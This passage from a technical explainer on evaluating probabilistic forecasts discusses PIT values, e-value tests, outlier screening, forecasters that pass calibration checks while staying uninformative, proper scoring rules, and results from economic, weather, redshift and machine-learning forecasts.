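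If outcomes spread 1.25 times as widely as forecast, the logarithm of the product can grow on average by at most 0.058 per forecast, the Kullback–Leibler divergence given earlier. The product therefore takes about 50 forecasts to reach 20, even if the analyst knows the fault from the start. It takes longer if the analyst has to learn the shape from the data, and Arnold and colleagues set the first ten e-values to 1 while the estimates stabilise. In their simulations with 360 forecasts, the tests had similar power to standard ones when the analyst could stop at any time, but less when the analyst used only the final product.

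A bet that the PIT histogram is U-shaped loses when the PIT values start to form a hump, so the product can fall while the forecasts are still wrong. Arnold and colleagues found an example in wind forecasts for Schwerin, Germany. The product had passed 10 million by the end of 2011, but then the direction of the bias changed. By the end of the study, the product was close to zero and the overall histogram was nearly flat. The earlier rejection remains valid because the guarantee covers the highest value the product ever reaches.

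*Sequentially valid inference for probabilistic inflation forecasts* (Grob, Daniele and Ziegel, 2026) reports the same kind of cancellation in one-month forecasts of US inflation from a dynamic factor model, which summarises many economic series in a few common factors. The forecasts were too wide in the 1990s and too narrow in the early 2000s. The product reached about 10,000 in the 1990s, but a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on the full sample gave a p-value of 0.97.

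At longer horizons of h steps, the method also splits the forecasts into h groups. It keeps a separate product for each group, averages the highest value each product has reached so far, and multiplies the threshold by e × ln h, where e is about 2.718. For monthly forecasts a year ahead, the 5% threshold rises from 20 to 135, and each group gets only one new value a year. Grob and colleagues report that the tests often lost power as the horizon grew, although the inflation surge of 2021 and 2022 was large enough for the tests to detect faults even in year-ahead forecasts.

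A PIT value of exactly 0 or 1 would make the product zero or infinite, so both groups of researchers leave such values out. The tests therefore miss cases where a forecast ruled out something that then happened, so Grob and colleagues record how often this occurs.

### Screening many outcomes for outliers

Ville's inequality limits the chance of a false alarm over repeated looks at one sequence, but Grob and colleagues monitored 108 sequences, covering nine forecasting methods at four horizons in three regions. At a 1% threshold, about one of them could give a false alarm even if every forecast were correct. Screening individual outcomes raises the same problem. Among 1,000 correct forecasts, an average of 2.7 residuals lie beyond ±3, and the chance of at least one is 93%.

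A Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of outcomes. The cut-off for r then depends on how many outcomes the analyst screens:

| Outcomes screened | Cut-off for the size of r |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.96 |
| 100 | 3.48 |
| 1,000 | 4.06 |
| 10,000 | 4.56 |

The chance of flagging even one outcome is then at most 5% if all the forecasts are right. This suits an analyst for whom any false alarm has serious consequences, but it misses many real outliers.

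If the analyst can tolerate a few false alarms, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is usually more useful. It limits the expected share of false alarms among the flagged outcomes, for example to 10%. The analyst converts each residual to a two-sided p-value, sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, and finds the last one that is no larger than 10% × i/n, where i is its rank and n is the number of outcomes. The analyst then flags that outcome and all those before it. With 1,000 outcomes, the tenth p-value meets this condition if it is at most 0.001, which corresponds to a residual of at least 3.29 in absolute value. If ten residuals are that large, the procedure flags all ten outcomes, while Bonferroni would flag only those with residuals beyond 4.06.

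Both corrections depend on accurate probabilities far out in the tails, where standardised residuals are least reliable. If the workshop's 1,000 exponential forecasts are right, about six repairs will have z above 4.06, although the correction is meant to limit the chance of any false alarm to 5%. PIT residuals avoid this error, but when they are computed from simulated draws with the midpoint method, each forecast needs about 20,000 draws for r to reach 4.06.

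Forecasts that are too narrow overall also produce outliers. If outcomes are spread 1.25 times as widely as forecast, the chance that at least one of 1,000 residuals passes the Bonferroni cut-off is about 69%. The analyst should therefore test the spread of all the residuals before looking for a special cause of any one outlier.

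## What a passed check does not show

Correct forecasts give uniform PIT values, but so can forecasts that are wrong every time, or right on average but useless for the case at hand. If faulty forecasts give exactly uniform PIT values, no test of uniformity can detect the fault, however many forecasts the analyst collects.

### Three forecasters who pass

Gneiting and colleagues built a simulation around this problem in their 2007 paper. Each day has a state μ, which varies from day to day as a standard normal variable. The outcome is normal with mean μ and variance 1, written N(μ, 1). You can think of μ as everything a meteorologist could know today about tomorrow's temperature. Three forecasters use it differently:

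- The ideal forecaster knows μ and states N(μ, 1).
- The climatological forecaster ignores μ and states N(0, 2) every day.
- The unfocused forecaster knows μ but tosses a coin. After heads, the forecast is an equal mixture of N(μ, 1) and N(μ + 1, 1). After tails, it is an equal mixture of N(μ, 1) and N(μ − 1, 1).

The ideal and climatological forecasters both have uniform PIT values, by the proof in the first section. The proof applies to the climatological forecaster because the outcome is the sum of μ and an independent standard normal error, so over all days it follows N(0, 2), the distribution this forecaster always states.

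The unfocused forecaster never states the right distribution, so this case needs its own argument. Let x = y − μ, which is standard normal, and let A(x) = ½[Φ(x) + Φ(x − 1)]. After heads, the PIT value is u = A(x). After tails, it is ½[Φ(x) + Φ(x + 1)], which equals A(x + 1). For any p, let a be the point where A(a) = p. Then u ≤ p means x ≤ a after heads and x ≤ a − 1 after tails. Heads and tails are equally likely, so

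P(u ≤ p) = ½[Φ(a) + Φ(a − 1)] = A(a) = p.

The errors after heads and after tails cancel exactly. The stated median is half a unit too high after heads, so 69% of outcomes fall below it, and half a unit too low after tails, so 31% do.

Testing for independence doesn't help either, because the days are independent and so are all three sets of PIT values. Over 10,000 simulated days, the forecasters differed only in how wide their intervals were:

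| Forecaster | Outcomes inside the 90% interval | Average width of the 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 90.0% | 3.29 |
| Unfocused | 90.1% | 3.68 |
| Climatological | 90.7% | 4.65 |

Following an example by Hamill, Gneiting and colleagues also simulated a forecaster who mixes some forecasts that are too high, some that are too low and some that are too wide. The PIT values are not quite uniform, but their cumulative distribution is never more than 0.32 percentage points from the uniform one. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test's cut-off falls to that distance only with about 180,000 forecasts.

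An example by Pion and Vazquez is more extreme. Suppose an unknown function equals c everywhere, and an analyst checks a model of it at points x drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The model's forecast at x is normal with mean c + Φ⁻¹(x) and variance 1, so the predicted means range over the whole number line. The PIT value at x is still exactly 1 − x, which is uniformly distributed.

### Galaxies and wind speeds

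Something similar happened in astronomy. A galaxy's redshift measures how much the expansion of the universe has stretched its light, and it indicates how far away the galaxy is. Large surveys estimate redshifts from brightness in a few colour filters, and many methods give the estimate as a probability distribution. *Evaluation of probabilistic photometric redshift estimation approaches* (Schmidt, Malz and colleagues, 2020) compared twelve methods on simulated galaxies. It supplied 44,404 galaxies with known redshifts for training and tested the methods on 399,356 others.

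One of the twelve methods, trainZ, was designed to ignore each galaxy's brightness and give every galaxy the same distribution, the distribution of redshifts in the training set. It beat the other eleven on the measures based on PIT values. The table compares it with three of the others.

| Method | PIT values below 0.0001 or above 0.9999 (should be 0.02%) | Density loss (lower is better) | Scatter of point estimates |
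|---|---|---|---|
| trainZ | 0.02% | −0.83 | 0.181 |
| SkyNet | 0.01% | −7.89 | 0.022 |
| ANNz2 | 2.65% | −6.88 | 0.027 |
| FlexZBoost | 2.02% | −10.60 | 0.015 |

The density loss estimates, up to a constant, the average squared difference between the stated density and the true one. TrainZ came last on this measure, and FlexZBoost, whose designers had optimised it for this loss, came first. The last column gives the typical relative error when the most probable redshift is used as a point estimate. For trainZ, this error was about nine times the survey's target of 0.02.

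Schmidt and colleagues warn that PIT measures "can be gamed by a trivial estimator". ANNz2's results suggest that a serious method can also do well on these measures without estimating densities comparably well. Its training gave extra weight to galaxies whose PIT values matched the desired distribution, and it was among the best of the real methods on the PIT measures but only ninth of twelve on the density loss. A measure of point estimates had a similar weakness. It counted errors larger than three times a method's own scatter, and trainZ, the trivial estimator, had none because its scatter was enormous.

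trainZ was calibrated because its training galaxies came from the same population as the test galaxies. With an unrepresentative training set, it would fail the PIT check too. Astronomers do use closely related methods to estimate the redshift distribution of a whole group of galaxies, which doesn't require a good forecast for each one.

Gneiting and colleagues' wind forecasts show a milder version of the problem in real data. They compared three methods on 5,136 two-hour-ahead forecasts for a wind farm on the border of Oregon and Washington. The simplest, persistence, started from the latest wind speed and used its own 19 most recent errors to form a distribution around it. Its PIT histogram looked uniform, whereas the histogram for a standard time-series model had a hump. An analyst with only those two histograms would choose persistence. But persistence had wider 90% intervals than the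 time-series model, averaging 7.5 metres per second against 6.6, and a worse continuous ranked probability score, 1.20 against 1.12. A third method, which also used measurements from two other sites, had a uniform histogram, the narrowest intervals (5.3) and the best score (0.97). The correlations between persistence's PIT values did suggest a problem, though Gneiting and colleagues found them hard to interpret.

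### Stronger and weaker notions of calibration

Uniform PIT values are one of several possible requirements for a calibrated forecast. The requirements differ mainly in which cases the analyst groups together before comparing forecasts with outcomes. Gneiting and Resin (2021), in *Regression Diagnostics meets Forecast Evaluation*, arranged them in a hierarchy, which Resin, Yang and Gneiting (2026) extended in *Hierarchies of Calibration*. The main ones are:

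| Notion | Cases grouped together | Requirement | How to check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto-calibration | Same full predictive distribution | Outcomes follow that distribution | Rarely possible for continuous outcomes |
| Threshold calibration | Same stated probability of an outcome at or below a threshold | That event happens with the stated frequency, for every threshold | One diagram per threshold |
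| Quantile calibration | Same stated p-quantile | A fraction p of outcomes fall at or below it, for every p | One diagram per level p |
| PIT calibration | All cases | PIT values are uniform | One histogram |
| Marginal calibration | All cases | The average of the stated distributions matches the distribution of all outcomes | One plot |

Auto-calibration is the strongest form of calibration and implies all the others. It is hard to check because a forecaster seldom states exactly the same distribution twice. For continuous forecasts that cover the same range of values, threshold and quantile calibration are equivalent, and either one implies both PIT and marginal calibration. Some of these implications fail for discrete outcomes. Resin and colleagues construct a forecast for three possible outcomes that is quantile calibrated but neither PIT calibrated nor marginally calibrated.

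PIT calibration and marginal calibration don't imply each other. The unfocused forecaster is PIT calibrated but not marginally calibrated. On average, those forecasts give a 2.9% chance of an outcome above 3, but only 1.7% of outcomes are that high. A forecaster who gets the sign of μ wrong and always states N(−μ, 1) is marginally calibrated but not PIT calibrated. The average forecast is N(0, 2), which is the distribution of the outcomes, but the PIT residuals have a standard deviation of 2.24 instead of 1.

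Passing both checks is still not enough. Gneiting and Resin give an example with three possible outcomes, here called low, medium and high sales. A shop issues three different forecasts, each a third of the time. The last column gives the share of randomised PIT values in each quarter of the scale, from lowest to highest.

| Forecast | Stated chances of low, medium, high | Actual frequencies | PIT values in each quarter |
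|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50%, 25%, 25% | 50%, 10%, 40% | 25%, 25%, 10%, 40% |
| B | 25%, 50%, 25% | 10%, 80%, 10% | 10%, 40%, 40%, 10% |
| C | 25%, 25%, 50% | 40%, 10%, 50% | 40%, 10%, 25%, 25% |
| Average | 33%, 33%, 33% | 33%, 33%, 33% | 25%, 25%, 25%, 25% |

All three forecasts are wrong, but the bottom row is perfect. The shop also passes a check at each threshold. When it states a 25% chance of low sales, for example, low sales follow 10% of the time after forecast B and 40% of the time after forecast C, which averages to 25%. Checking medium sales alone reveals the fault, because they occur 10% of the time when the shop states 25% and 80% of the time when it states 50%.

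Such cancellation can't happen with yes-or-no outcomes. Gneiting and Ranjan prove that PIT calibration is equivalent to auto-calibration for these outcomes. Suppose it rains with frequency q on the days when a forecaster states a probability p of rain. The randomised u lies below 1 − p on the dry days and above it on the wet ones, so its density over all these days is (1 − q)/(1 − p) below 1 − p and q/p above it. Unless q equals p, the density has a step at 1 − p. The step is in a different place for each p, so the steps can't cancel, and the overall histogram is flat only if q equals p for every stated probability.

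An auto-calibrated forecast will pass the check based on the double transform that Yang proposed for counts. But Resin and colleagues show that for discrete outcomes a forecast can pass this check and fail the PIT check, or the reverse.

Even auto-calibration doesn't make a forecast useful. The climatological forecaster is auto-calibrated because it always states N(0, 2), which is the distribution the outcomes follow. So is someone who states the long-run frequency of rain every day. In Gneiting and Ranjan's terms, a forecast is ideal relative to a set of information if it is the correct distribution given that information, and the climatological forecast is ideal relative to the empty set. Every notion of calibration in the table compares outcomes only with the forecasts, so checking them can't show that the forecaster ignored relevant information.

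### Checking within subgroups

An analyst has to group the PIT values by relevant information to find out whether a forecaster ignored it. Outcomes fall above the climatological forecaster's median on 75% of days when μ is positive and on 25% of other days. For the ideal forecaster, both figures are 50%.

The analyst has to choose the right variable to group by, though. Grouping the unfocused forecaster's PIT values by μ does not reveal the error, because the coin toss is independent of μ, but grouping them by the predicted mean does. A high predicted mean is more likely after heads, when the forecast is too high, so 57% of outcomes fall below the forecast median when the predicted mean is positive and 43% when it is negative.

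*Recipes for Calibration Checks in Safety-Critical Applications* (2026) recommends grouping by the stated uncertainty. Wibbeke and colleagues do this when they compare the stated uncertainty with the size of the errors. Comparing it with the spread of the outcomes would be a mistake. Gneiting and Resin point out that the ideal forecaster would fail that comparison, because its stated standard deviation is always 1, while the outcomes, which also vary with μ, have a standard deviation of 1.41.

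With one or two explanatory variables, plots are enough. *Diagnostic Tools for Extreme Value Regression Models* (2026) notes that plots become infeasible with more variables, and uses PIT values to check a model region by region. *Trustworthy Predictive Distributions for Tail Events with Semiparametric Diagnostic Transport Maps* (2026) estimates how the whole distribution of PIT values changes with the explanatory variables. The forecast is right at a given combination of explanatory values only if the PIT values there are uniform. The estimate requires a separate calibration sample, which must be larger to distinguish between more similar combinations.

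A test for independence over time is also a kind of subgroup check, because it tests whether past PIT values predict the next one. Diebold (2021) made this point in *Unconditional and Conditional Density Forecast Calibration*, a blog post about Gneiting and Resin's paper, arguing that the independence requirement in the 1998 paper largely covers the conditional side of calibration. *Time-Varying Recalibration of Forecast Distributions* (2026) uses the term "complete calibration" for uniformity and independence together.

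That reply is right for forecasters who ignore something persistent. If μ had a correlation of 0.8 from one day to the next, the climatological forecaster's residuals would have a correlation of 0.4, which 100 forecasts would usually be enough to detect. But the unfocused forecaster would still pass, because u depends only on the coin and the day's random error. *Calibrated Probability Forecast Sequences and Measure-Valued Martingales* (2026) proves that if a sequence of forecasts is auto-calibrated, each PIT value is independent of the other PIT values and of the earlier forecasts and outcomes. An analyst can therefore strengthen the check by testing whether any of these predict u.

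### Proper scoring rules

Subgroup checks can find only the omissions that an analyst thinks to check for. A score can show that one forecaster has more information than another, but not what the extra information is.

A scoring rule gives each forecast a penalty that depends on the stated distribution and the outcome. It is proper if forecasters minimise their expected penalty by stating what they really believe. The logarithmic loss, −ln f(y), is proper, where f is the stated density. For the first two forecasters in the simulation, its expected values are

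- ideal: ½ ln(2π) + ½ = 1.42;
- climatological: ½ ln(2π × 2) + ½ = 1.77.

The final ½ in each line is half the average squared residual, which is the same for both forecasters because both are calibrated. The whole difference of 0.35 comes from the stated variances, so it reflects sharpness. The ideal forecaster's density at the outcome is 41% higher on a geometric average. A test that compares the two losses day by day has about an 80% chance of detecting this difference after 35 days, whereas a test of the PIT values would never detect it.

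In the simulation, the average logarithmic losses were 1.41 for the ideal forecaster, 1.53 for the unfocused one and 1.75 for the climatological one. The continuous ranked probability score, used above for the wind forecasts, gave the same order, with values of 0.56, 0.63 and 0.78. This score is the integral over all x of the squared difference between F(x) and a step function that jumps from 0 to 1 at the outcome. It has the same units as the outcome and equals the absolute error for a point forecast. It also stays finite when the forecast gave zero density at the outcome, in which case the logarithmic loss is infinite. *Enhancing Photometric Redshift Estimation for LSST with a Hybrid LSTM-Mixture Density Network* (2026), a later study for the survey that Schmidt and colleagues had in mind, reports this score alongside PIT values.

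Gneiting and Resin split an average score into three parts:

score = miscalibration − discrimination + uncertainty.

Uncertainty is the score of a forecaster who always gives the overall distribution of outcomes. Discrimination is the improvement from telling cases apart, and miscalibration is the loss that recalibration could remove. In the simulation, uncertainty is 1.77. The ideal and climatological forecasters both have zero miscalibration, but discrimination is 0.35 for the ideal forecaster and zero for the climatological one.

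The same split applies to point forecasts. Gneiting and Resin use it to compare two models of butterfly numbers, a baseline with a mean squared error of 0.263 and a ridge regression with 0.224. Miscalibration was almost the same, at 0.031 for the baseline and 0.033 for the ridge regression, so the ridge regression had the lower error because of its better discrimination (0.502 compared with 0.461).

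An analyst might prefer to skip the score and choose the sharpest of the forecasters who pass the PIT check. If Gneiting and colleagues had to reduce their conclusions to one recommendation, it would be to assess sharpness. But they also show that a forecaster can be PIT calibrated and sharper than the truth. For example, suppose outcomes are normal with mean 0 and have a standard deviation of 1 on volatile days and 0.25 on calm days, which are equally common. A forecaster understates the difference:

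| | Width of the correct 90% interval | Width of the stated 90% interval | Outcomes inside the stated interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volatile days | 3.29 | 2.61 | 81% |
| Calm days | 0.82 | 1.31 | 99% |
| Average | 2.06 | 1.96 | 90% |

The pooled PIT values are exactly uniform if the two forecasts have suitable shapes. Someone choosing by interval width would prefer this forecaster to one who states the correct distributions. Only the true distribution minimises the expected value of a strictly proper score, so the correct forecasts would score better on average.

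### What a score leaves out

A score doesn't identify the kind of fault. In the simulation with the daily state μ, each of these three forecasters has an expected logarithmic loss of 1.77:

| Forecast | Mean of r | Standard deviation of r | PIT histogram | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right spread, mean 0.83 too high | −0.83 | 1 | Slopes down to the right | Lower the mean by 0.83 |
| Right mean, standard deviation 0.61 instead of 1 | 0 | 1.64 | U-shaped | Multiply the width by 1.64 |
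| Always N(0, 2) | 0 | 1 | Flat | Use information about μ |

The first two forecasters already know μ, and a simple correction based on their past residuals would bring their loss down to 1.42. No recalibration can help the third. The score alone does not show which forecasters can be improved this way. Pion and Vazquez therefore treat the two tools as complementary, using scores to measure overall skill and PIT values to show calibration errors more directly.

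A score also has no fixed target. A logarithmic loss of 1.42 is the best possible in this simulation but might be poor elsewhere, and recording the outcomes in centimetres instead of metres would add 4.6 to it. An analyst usually needs a second forecaster's score for comparison, whereas the PIT check always has the same target.

The best score does not guarantee calibration either. FlexZBoost had the lowest density loss of the twelve redshift methods, yet about 2% of its PIT values lay in the extreme tails, 100 times the share expected under calibration. Schmidt and colleagues attribute such excesses to galaxies whose true redshift lay outside the range to which the method gave any probability. The density loss did not reveal this excess, which matters to anyone using the distributions to judge how often a redshift could be badly wrong.

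## Results from economic, weather and machine-learning forecasts

Economists usually test the PIT values or PIT residuals of their forecasts. Weather forecasters combine a percentile check with one based on the size of the errors, and many machine-learning researchers check only whether z² averages 1. The same forecasts can pass one of these checks and fail another.

### US output growth and inflation

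Many economic models produce a normal distribution around their best guess. In *Evaluating predictive densities of US output growth and inflation*, Rossi and Sekhposyan (2014) tested whether such distributions were right, using 31 regressions for output growth and 31 for inflation. Each regression predicted the next quarter's value from the variable's own past and one other series, such as an interest rate or the money supply. They refitted each regression to the latest 40 quarters before every forecast. With data from 1959 to 2010, most regressions produced roughly 160 forecasts. The table shows how many of the 31 regressions for each variable passed each test at the 5% level.

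| Test | Output growth | Inflation |
|---|---|---|
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov, on u | 30 | 31 |
| Anderson–Darling, on u | 13 | 0 |
| Berkowitz, mean and variance of r | 2 | 0 |
| Doornik–Hansen, skewness and kurtosis of r | 31 | 31 |
| Ljung–Box, correlation over time in the squared deviations of u | 20 | 4 |

These forecast distributions are all normal, so r equals z and the Berkowitz test also checks the standardised residuals. It rejected all 31 inflation regressions, while the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on the PIT values rejected none. The disagreement comes from the choice of test, not the choice of residual. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test has little power to detect errors in spread, and the Anderson–Darling test rejected all 31 using the same PIT values.

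The Doornik–Hansen test, which checks the shape of the distribution, rejected none of the regressions, so the main fault seems to lie in the centre or the spread. Rossi and Sekhposyan, however, summarise the rejections from other tests as evidence against the normal distribution.

Estimation error may explain part of it. These are plug-in forecasts, and estimating four coefficients from 40 quarters of data would alone raise the standard deviation of the residuals from 1 to about 1.1. None of the tests allows for estimation error, which Rossi and Sekhposyan consider secondary. The Ljung–Box results suggest another fault, that large surprises in inflation came in clusters. A spread estimated from ten years of data adjusts too slowly to follow them.

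They also averaged the distributions from all the regressions. For output growth one quarter ahead, this average passed the test of mean and variance (p = 0.48) but failed the test of shape (p = 0.03). With so many tests, one p-value of 0.03 is weak evidence against the average's shape. For output growth one year ahead, the average passed every test, which supports the combined distribution. Rossi and Sekhposyan take this as support for normality, but an average of normal distributions with different means and variances is not normal.

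The single regressions also did better one year ahead. All 31 passed the mean-and-variance test for output growth, and 26 did for inflation. The test's lower power at this horizon could explain much of the improvement. Because year-ahead forecasts overlap, Rossi and Sekhposyan split them into four groups of about 40 and tested each group at the 1.25% level. If outcomes are spread 1.25 times as widely as forecast, the Berkowitz statistic averages about 21 with 160 independent forecasts, well above the cut-off of 6.0. With 40 forecasts it averages about 7, below the stricter cut-off of 8.8.

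### The Survey of Professional Forecasters

In this US survey, a panel of economists gives probability distributions for inflation and output growth. Rossi and Sekhposyan (2013), in *Conditional Predictive Density Evaluation in the Presence of Instabilities*, evaluated these distributions with a method that tests for changes over time. It compares the PIT values from the whole period with a uniform distribution and, for each possible break date, with the values up to that date, so it can detect opposite faults in two periods.

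The distributions for both variables failed. For current-year inflation, the estimated break came in the second quarter of 1979, around the time Paul Volcker became chairman of the Federal Reserve and monetary policy changed sharply. For current-year output growth, it came at the end of 1985. The year-ahead distributions had breaks in the mid to late 1990s, although the break for output growth was not statistically significant. In general, the distributions were wrong both before and after the break, but in different ways, so a correction learned from the earlier period could have made the later forecasts worse.

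### The spread-error ratio and the rank histogram

Weather forecasters often summarise an ensemble with the spread-error ratio, also called the spread-skill ratio:

ratio = √(average ensemble variance / mean squared error of the ensemble mean).

The mean of a small ensemble is noisy, so *Rigorous uncertainty quantification of probabilistic AI weather forecasts with conformal prediction* (2026) subtracts the average ensemble variance, divided by the number of members, from the squared error before computing the ratio of spread to error. The ratio should then be close to 1. A value below 1 usually means the ensemble is too narrow, as long as its mean is unbiased.

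The ratio of ensemble spread to root-mean-square error in effect checks the variance of the standardised residuals, z. If every forecast has the same spread and there are many members, the ratio is 1 divided by the root mean square of z, so a ratio of 0.8 corresponds to a root mean square of 1.25. If the spread varies, the ratio gives more weight to the forecasts with the largest variances and errors. The ratio uses only means and variances, whereas the rank histogram is a PIT check and depends on the whole distribution.

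The two can disagree for rainfall. Take the earlier rainfall distribution, with 70% dry days and an exponential amount averaging 5 mm on the others. Over all days, it has a mean of 1.5 mm and a standard deviation of 3.6 mm. Suppose the members of a weather model's ensemble follow a gamma distribution with the same mean and standard deviation. This distribution is skewed, with most of its probability near zero. The spread-error ratio is 1, as it should be, but every member has at least a trace of drizzle every day, so on the 70% of days that are dry, the observation ranks below every member.

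Many of those members have too little rain for a gauge to measure. Suppose the analyst counts every amount below 0.1 mm as zero, for members and observations alike, and breaks ties at random. This hardly changes the spread-error ratio, but the lowest of ten bars now holds 14% of the observations instead of 70%. The histogram still isn't flat:

| Bar | 1 to 4, each | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
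| Observations out of 100 | 14.3 | 13.4 | 1.2 | 2.5 | 4.9 | 8.6 | 12.2 |

The tall bars on the left remain because about 71% of days are dry in the observations, compared with only 49% in the ensemble members. The gap in the middle occurs because very light rain is much rarer in reality than in the model.

Dry cases dominate rainfall data, so how the analyst treats them matters a great deal. Lemaire, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *RainAtlas*, took random samples of hourly rainfall maps, each about 500 km across. Only 0.9% of the US maps and 8.9% of the European ones had rain in more than half of their grid cells. *IRENE* (2026), which describes a machine-learned model for predicting rain over Italy from radar, sets every intensity below 0.037 mm per hour to zero before ranking. It does this for the observations and for every model it compares, so no model gains or loses by producing traces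 of rain that the others cannot represent.

Like repair times, wind speed cannot fall below zero, so standardised residuals mislead in the same way on calm days. The rank histogram doesn't have this problem.

### When the two checks miss the same fault

The spread-error ratio can also mislead when all the distributions are normal. Dirkson and Buehner (2025), in *Are we misdiagnosing ensemble forecast reliability?*, simulated 100,000 forecasts with 50 members each. In their first experiment, the ensemble mean was 0.3 too low and the members were spread too widely around it. The squared bias (0.09) and the variance of the remaining error (0.06) added up to the ensemble variance (0.15), so the ratio was 1, but the rank histogram was both sloped and humped. With these numbers, about 21% of outcomes fall in the highest tenth of the PIT scale and almost none in the lowest.

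In the second experiment, a bad forecast passed both checks. The forecasts were unbiased on average, but their day-to-day variance was 4, while that of the truth was 1. When the ensemble predicted an unusually warm day, for example, the day was typically cooler than forecast. The rank histogram was flat because these errors balanced over all the forecasts. A plot of r against the ensemble mean would reveal the fault, since the settings imply a correlation of −0.99.

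Dirkson and Buehner found the same pattern in five-day temperature forecasts from Canada's operational 20-member ensemble over two summer months. In a region of the southeastern United States, the forecasts were too warm on average and the rank histogram sloped. After they removed the average bias at each location, the histogram was approximately flat and the spread matched the error, but the ensemble still gave too high a probability to temperatures in the top 5% of the local range.

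Even when both checks find a fault, the usual remedy can be wrong. Dirkson and Buehner revisit a simulated ensemble whose members vary twice as much as the truth. The rank histogram is U-shaped and the spread is smaller than the error, so a forecaster would normally widen the ensemble. The right correction is to halve every member's distance from the long-run average, which also halves the spread and reduces the mean squared error from 1.0 to 0.1. Widening the ensemble with random noise flattens the histogram but leaves the large errors in place.

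### Machine-learned weather ensembles

Several recent evaluations report both rank histograms and spread-error ratios. *FourCastNet 3* (2025) describes a machine-learned global model and compares its 50-member ensemble with reconstructed weather for 2020, starting two forecasts a day. The rank histograms indicated too much spread six hours ahead and too little from 24 hours, but gradually flattened at longer lead times. Those for temperature and geopotential, a measure of the height of pressure levels, were also slightly lopsided, which suggests a bias. The paper interprets a spread-error ratio close to 1 as a sign that observations and predictions are interchangeable, but Dirkson and Buehner's experiments show that the ratio can be close to 1 even when they aren't.

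In *Uncertainty-Aware End-to-End AI Weather Forecasting* (2026), the ensemble was far too narrow at the start of the forecast, with ratios between 0.43 and 0.68 across six variables. One day ahead, the ratios ranged from 0.91 for temperature near the ground to 1.10 for sea-level pressure. The two outermost ranks together held 3.1% to 5.5% of cases, compared with 4% for a calibrated ensemble.

For the height of the 500 hPa pressure level, the highest rank held 3.6% of cases and the lowest 1.7%, when each should hold about 2%. The paper attributes this imbalance to forecasts that were too low on average. The two ranks' combined share of 5.3% might, on its own, suggest an ensemble that is slightly too narrow. A spread-error ratio cannot show the direction of a bias because it uses only squared errors.

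The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) has run a machine-learned ensemble alongside its physics-based one since July 2025. Kocsis and Baran (2026), in *AI and physics-based weather forecasting*, compared the two ensembles' wind-speed forecasts at 9,246 weather stations over the first five months. They used 50 members from each system and lead times of one to 15 days, with about 1.4 million forecasts per system at each lead time. Before statistical correction, the physics-based forecasts were substantially better at every lead time. Correction improved both systems and greatly reduced the difference, which remained significant mostly at short lead times.

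Much of the original gap could therefore be corrected. Kocsis and Baran assessed the forecasts with rank histograms, breaking ties at random, and with interval coverage and the continuous ranked probability score. Part of any mismatch at a station comes from comparing a forecast for the nearest grid point with a ten-minute average observed at one place.

An average ratio of 1 also doesn't show that the ensemble's spread is larger on days when its errors tend to be larger. *Xaurora* (2026) therefore groups grid points by their spread and compares spread with error in each group. If the ensemble doesn't distinguish uncertain cases from predictable ones, multiplying every spread by the same factor cannot produce a good result on this check.

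*Stochastically Perturbed Weights* (2026) applies such a check to 112 forecast dates. It turns models that give a single forecast into ensembles by randomly changing their internal weights. Ten days ahead, these ensembles' errors were 4.0 to 7.3 times as large in the tenth of cases with the largest spread as in the tenth with the smallest. For models trained to give probabilistic forecasts, the factor was 8.9 to 14.0. Spread helped indicate how large errors would be in both cases, but the check covers only means and variances, so it cannot show whether the distributions have the right shape.

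### Machine-learning models that state a mean and a standard deviation

Many regression models in machine learning give a prediction m and an uncertainty s, but no full distribution. Researchers can check the average uncertainty by comparing the mean of z² with 1, or by comparing the mean squared error with the mean of s². The second is the same comparison as the spread-error ratio.

Pernot (2024), in *Negative impact of heavy-tailed uncertainty and error distributions*, showed on published datasets that the two methods can lead to different conclusions. The cause is heavy tails, meaning that a few cases have much larger errors or stated uncertainties than the rest. These cases dominate the mean squared error and the mean variance, and make the confidence intervals for both unreliable.

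For example, suppose a model assigns s = 1 to 999 predictions whose errors have a root mean square of 1.5, and s = 50 to one more prediction whose error is 10. The mean of z² is 2.25, which correctly shows that the model was overconfident in nearly every case. But the mean squared error is 2.3 and the mean variance is 3.5, so comparing those two makes the model look underconfident.

Pernot concludes that the mean of z² is the more reliable of the two, but advises great care when z has heavy tails, because a few large values can then dominate the mean. For a correct Student t forecast with 4 degrees of freedom or fewer, the standard deviation of z² is infinite. The squared PIT residual r² avoids this problem, but computing it requires the full distribution.

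### General-purpose time-series models

Some newer models supply quantiles or full distributions. *Beyond Accuracy* (Adler, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tested five models pretrained on large collections of time series. It applied them to six datasets without further training and compared them with two established methods, ARIMA and N-BEATS. The number of forecasts ranged from 1,800 for heart rates to 360,490 for hourly data on reviews. Many of these forecasts overlap (the heart-rate data contain only six series), so they provide less evidence than the same number of independent forecasts would.

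Calibration error was the average gap between stated and observed frequencies at nine quantiles, from 10% to 90%. The general-purpose models were better calibrated than the two older methods, with gaps mostly close to or below 5 percentage points. They were not consistently over- or underconfident, except on monthly patent data, where every method was overconfident.

A larger study a year later, *Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration in Probabilistic Time Series Foundation Models*, had less favourable results. It covers 14 models on 55 dataset configurations and is the source of the recalibration results above. The table gives the gaps before recalibration for five of the models, in percentage points and measured in the same three ways.

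| Model | All forecast steps pooled | Each step separately | Each step, allowing for the predicted value |
|---|---|---|---|
| TiRex | 5.0 | 8.0 | 11.6 |
| Chronos-Bolt-Base | 5.1 | 8.0 | 12.0 |
| Chronos-2 | 6.4 | 9.2 | 12.3 |
| TimesFM-2.5 | 7.4 | 10.1 | 12.5 |
| Sundial-Base | 14.7 | 16.8 | 19.6 |

The two studies largely agree where they measure the same thing. Both tested TiRex and versions of Chronos-Bolt, and both found pooled gaps of around 5 points. The later study's conclusion is harsher because its method prevents errors at different forecast steps, or at high and low predicted values, from cancelling. Some increase from left to right would occur by chance even with a perfect model, since smaller groups are noisier. But among model-dataset combinations with at least 50 forecast windows, the increase from the first column to the second was statistically significant in 86%, and from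 the second to the third in 69%.

Sundial's errors were large enough to show up without any grouping. Its 80% intervals contained only 40% of outcomes. If the forecasts and outcomes were both normally distributed and the forecasts were correctly centred, this coverage would mean that the outcomes were spread about 2.4 times as widely as forecast.

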